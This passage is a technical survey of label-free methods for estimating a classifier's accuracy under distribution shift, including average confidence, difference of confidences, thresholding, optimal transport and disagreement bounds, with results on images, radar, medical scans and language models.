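Hekler and colleagues compared three older networks (ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). The newer networks and the Vision Transformer were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 and Swin were trained only on the 1,000 classes.

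On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt got 86.2% right with a calibration error of 9.4 points, while the ViT got 81.8% right with an error of 3.8. Plots of accuracy against confidence showed that the newer networks tended to be underconfident.

On the 95 corrupted datasets, all six networks lost accuracy as the corruption became more severe. Calibration error rose with severity for the older networks but fell for the newer ones. The same split appeared on ImageNet-V2. On ImageNet-A, the older networks' calibration error rose sharply, while the newer networks' stayed fairly stable and ConvNeXt's fell slightly.

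Shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in the newer networks too. This brought them closer to calibration or made them slightly overconfident, but ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shift.

The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the calibration error, so ConvNeXt's AC on ImageNet-A must have been within about 9 points of its true accuracy. For the networks tested in 2021, AC was nearly 50 points too high on these photographs, though people had selected them to fool ResNet-50, not ConvNeXt.

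### AC too low, plain DoC too high

AC's error is the target gap, and plain DoC's error is the change in the gap. Suppose a classifier is underconfident by $u$ points on source data, and a shift raises its gap by $r$ points. Then

$$\text{AC} - a_T = r - u, \qquad \text{DoC} - a_T = r.$$

If $r$ lies between 0 and $u$, the true accuracy is higher than AC and lower than plain DoC. AC is the better estimate when $r$ is more than half of $u$.

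If ConvNeXt's calibration error consists entirely of underconfidence, then $u$ is 9.4 and its average confidence on ImageNet is about 77%. The table shows what would follow for different shifts, in percentage points.

| Rise in the gap | Error of AC | Error of plain DoC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.4 | 0 |
| 3 | −6.4 | +3 |
| 4.7 | −4.7 | +4.7 |
| 9.4 | 0 | +9.4 |
| 15 | +5.6 | +15 |

The newer networks typically show a rise of 3 points on ImageNet-V2, where their calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points. If accuracy dropped from 86.2% to 76.2% under such a shift, AC would estimate the new accuracy as 69.8% and plain DoC would estimate it as 79.2%.

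These errors are inferred, because Hekler and colleagues report calibration error, not average confidence. The inference fails if a network is underconfident at some confidence levels and overconfident at others. If a quarter of ConvNeXt's calibration error came from overconfident predictions, its source gap would be only −4.7 points. Li and colleagues describe such a mixture across rare and common classes.

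*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares AC with plain DoC, and some of its results seem to fit this pattern. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the features of CLIP, a large network that matches images with text. One benchmark was OfficeHome, which contains art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs of everyday objects. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true accuracy, so a 20% error at 50% accuracy is 10 percentage points.

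| OfficeHome group | AC | Plain DoC |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 19.7 | 44.4 |
| Clip art | 15.0 | 28.8 |
| Product | 63.1 | 75.4 |
| Real world | 21.9 | 28.9 |

The researchers calculated each estimate with and without temperature scaling and kept the version with the lower error. Scaling usually makes AC and plain DoC nearly equal, so AC's advantage probably came from the unscaled probabilities. If so, subtracting the source gap made the estimate worse. This would happen if the gap was negative on source data and rose a lot on the target, but it could also happen if a large positive gap shrank. The paper reports no signed errors that could rule out the second explanation.

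On ImageNet-V2, plain DoC had a lower error than AC (8.4% against 15.5%). That also fits an underconfident classifier, because plain DoC should do better when the gap rises only a little. But plain DoC would also do better than AC if the classifier were overconfident.

### Label smoothing

One known cause of underconfidence is *label smoothing*, which lowers the correct class's target probability in training. With $K$ classes and a smoothing strength of $\lambda$, the correct class gets a target of $1 - \lambda + \lambda/K$ instead of 1, and every other class gets $\lambda/K$ instead of 0. For $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the correct class's target is 0.9001.

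Imagine a network that learns perfectly from smoothed labels and would otherwise give the true probability of every class, on source and target data alike. Its confidence is $(1-\lambda)$ times the true probability of its answer, plus $\lambda/K$. Averaging over a dataset with accuracy $a$ gives

$$\text{AC} = (1-\lambda)\,a + \frac{\lambda}{K},$$

and therefore

$$\text{AC} - a_T = -\lambda\left(a_T - \frac{1}{K}\right), \qquad \text{DoC} - a_T = \lambda\,(a_S - a_T).$$

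AC is too low whenever the network does better than guessing, and plain DoC is too high whenever accuracy falls. If accuracy falls from 86% to 66% with $\lambda = 0.1$, AC is 6.6 points too low and plain DoC is 2 points too high. Real networks also tend to become overconfident under shift, which raises both estimates.

At ConvNeXt's accuracy, label smoothing of 0.1 would produce a source gap of −8.6 points, close to the model's calibration error of 9.4. This could be a coincidence. Hekler and colleagues think the architecture, the pretraining data or the training methods could explain the underconfidence, but they didn't isolate the cause.

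Label smoothing may also be why EfficientNet-NoisyStudent's calibration before temperature scaling did not worsen under corruption in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. This underconfident family was the only one in the study trained with label smoothing. To test this explanation, the researchers trained another EfficientNet with different amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, the best amount depended on how severe the corruption was, because smoothing lowered confidence by an amount that happened to suit some shifts. After scaling, the network trained without smoothing was best calibrated at every severity.

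This may also explain why Roschewitz and colleagues got the best-calibrated unscaled probabilities on natural shifts by combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which penalises a network for concentrating its probability on few classes. Lower confidence everywhere can help AC on the target but not plain DoC, as with the texture photographs in the same study.

### Are newer networks better calibrated?

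*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared 180 models from 16 families. Its main conclusion was that newer architectures were better calibrated than older ones. Recent families such as Vision Transformers combined high accuracy with low calibration error, and their calibration worsened more slowly under corruption.

Hekler and colleagues found that this trend had reversed for unscaled probabilities on ordinary ImageNet images, where their more accurate networks had larger calibration errors. But after temperature scaling, ConvNeXt's error was 1.6 points and the ViT's was 2.1. Their results therefore revise the claim about unscaled probabilities, but don't show that newer networks are worse calibrated once their general underconfidence is removed.

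The evidence on pretraining also differs between the two papers. In 2021, one kind of ResNet had calibration errors after scaling of 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points when pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, respectively. But Hekler and colleagues credit extensive pretraining for the newer networks' stability under shift. Both could be right if the similarity of the pretraining images to the final task matters more than their number.

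Their evidence comes from ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT networks fine-tuned on breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. They also applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin photographs. After fine-tuning, calibration error rose with classification error for all four networks, including the two newer ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that a ConvNeXt classifier will be underconfident on X-rays just because ConvNeXt was underconfident on ImageNet, but it can measure the source gap on its own labelled X-rays.

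### Temperature scaling under severe shift

For an underconfident network, temperature scaling usually yields a temperature below one, which raises its confidences. Scaling worked well for the newer networks on source data and at the two mildest levels of corruption, but under severe shift it sometimes made calibration worse.

Temperature scaling raised EVA's calibration error by 1.8 points at the fourth of five severity levels and by 3.4 points at the fifth. It also worsened EVA's calibration on ImageNet-V2. For ConvNeXt, it improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. Three more flexible recalibration methods failed in the same cases, so the use of a single temperature did not cause the failures.

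Scaling removes the negative source gap, which would otherwise offset some of the overconfidence caused by the shift. AC then becomes nearly the same as plain DoC, and both overestimate accuracy by about as much as the gap has risen. EVA's results suggest that unscaled AC would have been the best of these estimates at the highest severities, but this too is inferred from calibration error rather than from measurements of the estimates.

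Raising the confidences can also make plain DoC worse. In the earlier example of a two-class classifier with logit differences of 2 and 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the fall in confidence from 15 points to 10. Plain DoC therefore predicts a smaller drop in accuracy.

Scaling generally helped ResNet-50 and the ViT on both natural datasets, though less on ImageNet-A. Even after scaling, the newer networks had lower calibration errors than the older ones under severe shift.

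### Large networks for satellite images

Extensive pretraining doesn't guarantee an underconfident classifier. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Some were pretrained on satellite and aerial images, others on general photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier on the features for each of four datasets.

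On clean images, the satellite encoders had an average accuracy of 84.7% and a calibration error of 3.4 points. The general encoders had an average accuracy of 83.9% and a calibration error of 3.8 points. The researchers then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. The table gives the average accuracy of all 16 encoders.

| Corruption | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
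|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

Unlike most work on calibration, this study reports the signed difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which is AC's error. The difference was positive for almost every encoder and grew with severity, so AC would have overestimated accuracy, most of all where accuracy had fallen furthest.

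With clouds at severity 3, the calibration error was 40.0 points for the satellite encoders and 24.1 for the general ones. If nearly all of that was overconfidence, AC overestimated accuracy by about the same amounts. Plain DoC would have done little better, because it subtracts only the source gap, which was at most about 4 points given the small calibration errors on clean images.

Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperatures on 400 clean images per dataset. Under the same clouds, temperature scaling raised the satellite encoders' error from 40.0 to 40.3 points and the general encoders' error from 24.1 to 25.1. These increases were small compared with the harm scaling did to EVA.

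The satellite encoders may have been more overconfident because corruption changed their features too little. On a scale where 1 means that corruption left the relations between images' features intact, they averaged about 0.82 and the general encoders about 0.61. A linear classifier that receives nearly the same features is likely to stay about as confident, even if those features have lost the information needed to classify the image. But this is only a correlation, and the two groups also differed in size and architecture. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable features and was still the least overconfident of all.

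Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that represents uncertainty about its own fit, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud. It also tripled the calibration error on clean images, from 3.6 to 10.8 points. If that extra error was underconfidence, plain DoC would lose some of the improvement that AC gets, because it would add the confidence shortfall on clean images to its accuracy estimate under cloud.

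### Models that match images with text

CLIP and SigLIP can classify images without training on the classes, which is called *zero-shot* classification. They compare an image with a short text for each class and choose the class whose text is most similar. The similarities are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so applying softmax to them directly gives nearly equal probabilities.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with the right class and 0.20 with each of 999 others. The model's confidence is then 0.11%, barely above the 0.10% of a uniform guess, although it has clearly picked one class. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* found this extreme underconfidence in CLIP on a range of datasets.

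AC is useless on such probabilities because it estimates an accuracy of about 0.1% however good the model is. Plain DoC fails because confidence barely changes. If the difference in similarity fell from 0.10 to 0.05 on new images, confidence would fall by only 0.005 percentage points, so plain DoC would predict almost no change in accuracy.

The similarities need a much lower temperature. In the example, a temperature of 0.01 gives a confidence of 96%, but 0.02 gives only 13%. A modest error in the temperature can therefore change AC greatly. According to the same 2026 paper, a temperature tuned on labelled source data often fails to transfer to shifted data. By contrast, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. The results probably differ because CLIP learns a scaling factor in training, and the 2026 results are for the similarities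 without it.

Few studies directly test the estimates on these models. The 2026 paper uses AC and DoC only to estimate the accuracy of ordinary classifiers, with CLIP and SigLIP providing additional predictions. The linear classifiers on CLIP's features in the OfficeHome test were not zero-shot either, because they were trained on labelled images. Deng and colleagues include zero-shot models, but they score each measure by how closely it correlates with accuracy. For a single model, this correlation can't distinguish AC from plain DoC or show how far off either estimate is.

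### Language models and multiple-choice questions

A language model can act as a classifier when it answers a multiple-choice question. Its confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any answer letter.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, compared models before and after *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the models were fairly well calibrated before post-training and consistently overconfident after it. Gemma-3-12B-Instruct had an average calibration error of 23.7 points, and GPT-4o had an error of 21.2 points on medical exam questions. AC would therefore tend to overestimate the accuracy of post-trained models even without distribution shift.

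Luo and colleagues reduce a post-trained model's overconfidence without labels by choosing a temperature that brings its probabilities close to those of a pretrained model. Using every question to choose the temperature makes the post-trained model underconfident. Suppose it answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question, but the pretrained model gives "yes" a probability of only 30%. Every finite temperature leaves the post-trained model's probability of "yes" above 50%, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, which gives both answers a probability of 50%.

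They solve this by using only questions on which the two models agree. This cut Gemma's average error to 8.6 points, compared with 9.8 for ordinary temperature scaling with labels. AC would then be off by at most 8.6 points for an average subject. They did not test AC or DoC as estimates of accuracy.

The 2024 paper on foundation models did test them, on GPT, OPT and Llama models fine-tuned for two tasks. For one task, the models were trained to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, then tested on passages from other sources. For the other, they judged whether one sentence follows from another. Errors are again percentages of the true score.

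| Target data | AC | Plain DoC |
|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia passages | 26.0 | 7.5 |
| New York Times | 26.0 | 2.8 |
| Reddit | 30.9 | 9.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 7.3 |
| Sentence pairs, other kinds of text | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Sentence pairs, another dataset | 3.8 | 8.4 |

On the new Wikipedia passages and the newspaper articles, the models did almost as well as on source data. Most of AC's large error on these two datasets must therefore have existed before the shift, which is why plain DoC could remove it. The last row shows that the correction can also make the estimate worse. These models had a new output layer for each task, so the results may not carry over to assistants that answer in ordinary text.

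Most work on current assistants addresses other questions about confidence. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) examines whether two small models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones on questions about degraded images. On the darkest images, one model, Qwen2-VL, fell from 99% to 22% accuracy. With four options, the highest probability is always at least 25%, so AC over those options would have been at least 3 points too high, however uncertain the model was.

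*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a test of AC. It measures the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy on seven kinds of multiple-choice task. This difference is the size of AC's error, but it doesn't show whether AC was too high or too low. The paper also estimates accuracy from small sets of labelled questions, and adding more questions reduced the error for every model tested.

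## Estimators designed to reduce or bound the overestimate

AC and plain DoC use only the mean confidence from the target data. Later methods use more of the information in the same outputs, such as how many confidences are high and which classes the classifier predicts. Another group of methods replaces the best estimate with a value that accuracy is unlikely to fall below.

### Counting confident answers

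Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces the mean with a count. The owner picks a threshold $t$ so that the share of source images with confidence above $t$ equals the source accuracy. The share of target images above the same threshold is then the estimate:

$$\text{ATC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat p_i > t].$$

With a threshold of 0.8, a wrong answer with confidence 0.7 adds nothing to ATC's count but adds 0.7 to the sum used to compute AC. ATC therefore removes the part of the overestimate that comes from moderately confident wrong answers. With two classes, the temperature also doesn't affect ATC's estimate, because it doesn't change which images are above the threshold.

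The signed error of ATC's accuracy estimate is the share of images that are misclassified but score above the threshold $t$, minus the share that are classified correctly but score below it. ATC chooses $t$ to make these two shares equal on source data, and its estimate is exact on the target if they are equal there too.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) can be less accurate than plain difference of confidences (DoC). Suppose 80% of source images have confidence 0.95 and the rest have 0.65, and the classifier gets 90% of the first group and 40% of the second right. Source accuracy is then 80%. ATC sets its threshold so that the share of source images above it equals source accuracy, which puts the threshold between the two levels. If half of the target images fall at each level, and the classifier is as accurate at each level as before, target accuracy is 65%. ATC predicts 50%, average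 confidence predicts 80%, and plain DoC is closest at 71%. But if the classifier got every image at 0.95 right and every image at 0.65 wrong, accuracy would fall from 80% on the source to 50% on the target, and ATC would be exact.

In practice the count usually works better than the mean, as it did in the 2026 comparison described earlier.

### Keeping the old class proportions

Under shift, a classifier often predicts some classes too often. In *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) compared the predicted class proportions with the true ones on corrupted CIFAR images and found that AC's error rose with the mismatch. Their method, confidence optimal transport (COT), assumes that the true class proportions are the same as in the source data.

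COT gives every target image a label, using each label as often as it occurs in the source data. It chooses the assignment that maximizes the mean predicted probability of the assigned labels, and this mean is its accuracy estimate. AC takes the same mean but gives every image its most probable class, so COT's estimate can never be higher than AC's.

Suppose half of the old hospital's patients had pneumonia. Of ten new X-rays, the classifier labels eight as pneumonia, five with confidence 0.95 and three with 0.70, and two as healthy with confidence 0.95. AC is 87.5%. COT assigns labels in the old hospital's proportions, so only five images can be labeled pneumonia. It labels the three least certain images healthy, and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.30 for each. COT's estimate is therefore 75.5%. If half of the new patients do have pneumonia, at least three of the classifier's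 predictions are wrong and its accuracy is at most 70%. COT's estimate is then still too high, but by 12 points less than AC.

Lu and colleagues also combined the two ideas in COTT, which counts the images whose assignment cost is above a threshold set on source data. The table gives the MAE in percentage points after temperature scaling.

| Target data | AC | Plain DoC | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
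| CIFAR-10, natural | 6.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 10.8 | 8.8 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, natural | 8.5 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 10.3 | 9.3 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Entity-30, new subclasses | 27.6 | 26.8 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| Nonliving-26, new subclasses | 31.4 | 30.5 | 19.9 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Tissue slides | 9.4 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Cell images | 5.2 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
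| Comments | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

COT had a lower error than AC on every dataset in the paper, and COTT cut the large errors on new subclasses by at least two thirds. But many of these benchmarks suit the assumption that class proportions stay the same. Corrupting an image doesn't change its label, so corrupted data has exactly the same class proportions as the original test set. On the comments, where the proportions change, COTT overestimated the error rate and did worst of the five, while plain DoC did best.

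### Radar echoes from the sea

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* tested these methods on radar echoes rather than photographs. A radar detector must decide whether an echo contains a target, such as a ship, or only clutter, here reflections from the waves. Clutter changes with the weather, and nobody can label the echoes as they arrive.

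The researchers used 71 groups of recordings, each about a minute long, that a coastal radar at Yantai, China, made over three days in November 2022. The targets were two steel buoys, passing cargo ships and a simulated target added to the recordings. They trained eight detectors on a single group each, with two detectors for each of four levels of sea roughness. They estimated every detector's accuracy on the other 70 groups, which gave 560 estimates.

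Most groups were easy, so an ordinary MAE would have reflected little of the error in cases where a detector failed. The researchers therefore divided the groups into intervals by true error rate, calculated the MAE within each interval, and averaged these MAEs with equal weight. The table shows this balanced error in percentage points. The researchers call their own two methods POT and TPOT, but the formulas are those of COT and COTT.

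| Number of classes | AC | Plain DoC | ATC | POT | TPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 27.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 35.8 | 32.5 | 29.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 37.0 | 33.7 | 30.4 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 38.3 | 35.1 | 31.8 | 9.5 | 6.2 |

Because of the balancing, these errors aren't comparable with the MAEs on images. The errors of AC and DoC grew with the detector's true error rate, so both were badly wrong when the detector was failing most. With two classes, confidence can't fall below 50%, so AC is at least 30 points too high for any detector whose accuracy has dropped to 20%.

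The transport methods succeed because they assume, as the researchers state, that the share of echoes from each kind of target hardly changes between training and use. That is plausible for moored buoys over three days, but less so for a busy port, where the number of ships varies with the hour.

### How predictions spread over classes

Deng and colleagues also look at which classes the classifier predicts, but they summarise the outputs in a single score. They put the softmax probabilities in a matrix $P$ with a row for each of $n$ target images and a column for each of $K$ classes, and compute

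$$\frac{\lVert P \rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n, K)\, n}},$$

where the *nuclear norm* $\lVert P \rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The score is high when the individual predictions are certain and the classes are about equally common among them. A classifier that is fully certain and spreads its answers evenly over ten classes scores 1. One that is fully certain but always gives the same answer scores about 0.32, though AC is 100% for both. The score thus catches a classifier that has confidently collapsed onto a few favourite classes.

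The nuclear norm isn't itself an accuracy estimate, so the owner has to convert it to one by fitting a line on labelled shifted datasets, as with fitted DoC. Deng and colleagues measured how well such lines fit using $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains. Across four groups of image datasets, $R^2$ averaged 0.98 for the nuclear norm, 0.97 for COT, 0.89 for ATC and about 0.86 for both AC and DoC. The difference was much larger for some networks. For a ConvNeXt on corrupted ImageNet images, $R^2$ was 0.54 for confidence and 0.97 for the nuclear norm. On corruptions that imitate depth and camera movement, ATC did slightly better than the nuclear norm, and AC was close behind.

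The researchers then made the classes in corrupted ImageNet unequal in size. AC and DoC continued to track accuracy even when the smallest class was a tenth the size of the largest. The nuclear norm and COT became unreliable once that ratio fell below 0.4. Predictions concentrated on a few classes can mean that the classifier is failing or that those classes are more common, and these two scores don't distinguish between the two cases.

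### A separate correction for each class

Li and colleagues have released their separate corrections for each predicted class, described earlier, as an open-source tool called MOVAL.

For accuracy, class-wise DoC was only slightly better than plain DoC. On skin photographs from seven outside collections, uncorrected AC was off by 20.8 points, plain DoC by 15.3 and class-wise DoC by 15.1. Correcting each class separately can't help much when new cameras and clinics raise the confidence gap in every class. Setting a separate ATC threshold for each class helped more, reducing the error from 8.3 points to 6.0.

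The gain was far larger on MRI scans, where the aim was to estimate the F1 score of the outlines a network draws. The table gives the MAE in points.

| Scans | No correction | Plain DoC | Class-wise DoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, altered by a program | 17.8 | 17.4 | 5.6 |
| Heart, other sites | 15.9 | 15.5 | 2.4 |
| Prostate, altered by a program | 12.7 | 12.5 | 3.4 |
| Prostate, other collections | 18.9 | 18.8 | 9.5 |
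| Brain lesions, altered by a program | 23.2 | 23.1 | 4.3 |
| Brain lesions, other scanners | 51.8 | 51.7 | 33.9 |

Plain DoC barely helps here because nearly every point in a scan is background, which the network labels correctly and with high confidence. The overall gap between confidence and accuracy on source scans is therefore close to zero, and subtracting it does not correct the overconfidence about the lesion. The class-wise version fits its correction to each structure's F1 score on source scans, so some of the improvement comes from using the right measure.

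Even so, it was off by 34 points for brain lesions on other scanners. The correction comes from source data, and a class's confidence gap may change on a new machine. Li and colleagues say their method suits changes of scanner or site if the patients are similar and doctors label the images in the same way. Averaging three differently corrected estimates reduced the error to 25.5 points on brain lesions and 3.9 on skin photographs. But they chose a different combination for each task, so the gain may not carry over to a new one.

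### A lower bound on accuracy

All of these methods can still overestimate accuracy. Rosenfeld and Garg looked for a figure that accuracy would almost never fall below. The fall in accuracy equals the classifier's disagreement with the true labels on target data minus its disagreement on source data. The true target labels are unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg trained a second classifier, the *critic*, and used its predictions in place of those labels. The critic learns to agree with the original classifier on source images and to disagree with it as often as possible on target images.

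If the critic's disagreement rises by at least as much as that of the true labels, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{target error} \le \text{source error} + (d_T - d_S) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}},$$

where $d_T$ and $d_S$ are the critic's rates of disagreement on the $n_T$ target and $n_S$ source images. Suppose the X-ray classifier gets 90% of source images right, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source images and 35% of target images. Accuracy has then fallen by at most 33 points, to 57%. With 5,000 images of each kind and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term takes off another 4.8 points, so the bound is about 52%.

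The critic is a linear classifier trained on the original network's internal features or its logits. The bound assumes that the true labels are no worse for the original classifier than the most damaging simple labelling the critic can find. Unlike calibration on the target, an owner can reason about whether this assumption is plausible. For example, if a network was trained to make source and target features indistinguishable, the critic has little difference between them to use. For such networks, the bound based on logits failed on a quarter of the shifts.

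*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tightens the bound. Where source and target images look alike, the critic is trained to both agree and disagree with the classifier on nearly the same images, and it ends up disagreeing more than necessary. Mishra and Liu train another model to tell source from target images, then push the critic less to disagree on target images that resemble source images. The table shows their results for networks trained without making source and target features indistinguishable, including their own run of the original bound.

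| Method | Share too high | Average excess when too high, points | MAE, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 90% | 11.9 | 10.9 |
| Plain DoC | 84% | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| ATC | 71% | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| COT | 75% | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| Original bound, features | 0% | – | 28.4 |
| Original bound, logits | 1% | 1.7 | 15.3 |
| ODD, features | 1% | 3.1 | 25.4 |
| ODD, logits | 7% | 2.9 | 11.9 |

ATC and COT have smaller average errors than AC and plain DoC, but they still overestimate accuracy in at least 70% of cases. The bounds show the opposite pattern. ODD with logits has about the same average error as AC, but it almost never overestimates accuracy.

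A simpler way to try to avoid overestimates is to subtract a margin from AC. Rosenfeld and Garg tried shifting or scaling each older method's estimates, learning the size of the adjustment on all datasets but one and testing it on the one left out. The adjusted estimates avoided overstating accuracy almost as often as intended, but their average errors were larger than the bound's.

### Identical X-rays, different assumptions

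Hospitals A and B from the earlier example, whose X-rays are identical, show what each method assumes. The classifier was 80% accurate at the old hospital. Cloudy lungs indicate pneumonia as often at A as they did at the old hospital, but much less often at B. The table ignores sampling error.

| Method | Result for both | Hospital A, accuracy 83% | Hospital B, accuracy 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC, plain DoC, class-wise DoC | 83% | exact | 11 points too high |
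| COT | 72.5% | 10.5 points too low | 0.5 points too high |
| Original disagreement bound | at least 56% | holds | holds |
| ODD | at least 80% | holds | fails by 8 points |

COT fails at A because pneumonia has become less common there, falling from 50% of patients to 35%. It is nearly right at B only by luck, since pneumonia has fallen even further. ODD assumes that the classifier makes no more mistakes on target images than on source images where the two look alike. Every X-ray at B looks like one from the old hospital, so its critic has no reason to disagree, but cloudy lungs no longer mean the same thing. (ATC is missing because this classifier has only two levels of confidence, and no threshold leaves 80% of source images above it.)

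The original bound holds at both hospitals, but it is 27 points too low at A. It can also fail. For example, a classifier might get 800 of 1,000 photographs right, and someone might keep only the 200 it got wrong. If the logits of those 200 are distributed like those of the full set, a critic that uses logits can't disagree more often on them than on the rest, so the bound stays at 80% even though the accuracy is zero.

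### When the simple estimates are enough

ATC and COT are not much more work than AC or plain DoC, so saving effort is not a strong reason to prefer the simpler methods. ATC needs the same labelled source data as plain DoC and stores one threshold instead of one gap. Lu and colleagues report that COT takes about ten seconds for 10,000 images. The bounds are much more work because they involve training new models for every target. Mishra and Liu trained 30 critics per dataset and kept the one whose disagreement rose most.

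A better reason to use AC or plain DoC is that neither requires the class frequencies on the target. They are sensible choices when the mix of classes is likely to change but the images are not, as when a hospital enters flu season with the same X-ray machine. Their estimates can still be wrong, as hospital B shows.

AC and plain DoC are adequate when the shift is mild, because there is little overestimate to remove. On Amazon reviews by new reviewers, Lu and colleagues found errors of 2.6 points for AC and 2.4 for plain DoC, compared with 1.6 for ATC and 2.0 for COTT. Few decisions would depend on that difference. If a model's owner has source labels and expects a more severe shift, ATC is usually the better first choice.

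It is hard to know whether a shift is mild. Li and colleagues suggest computing several confidence scores, such as maximum probability and entropy, and treating a large disagreement between their accuracy estimates as a warning. They also advise labelling some target images when the predicted mix of classes differs greatly from the original mix, or when the estimated accuracy is below what the application requires.
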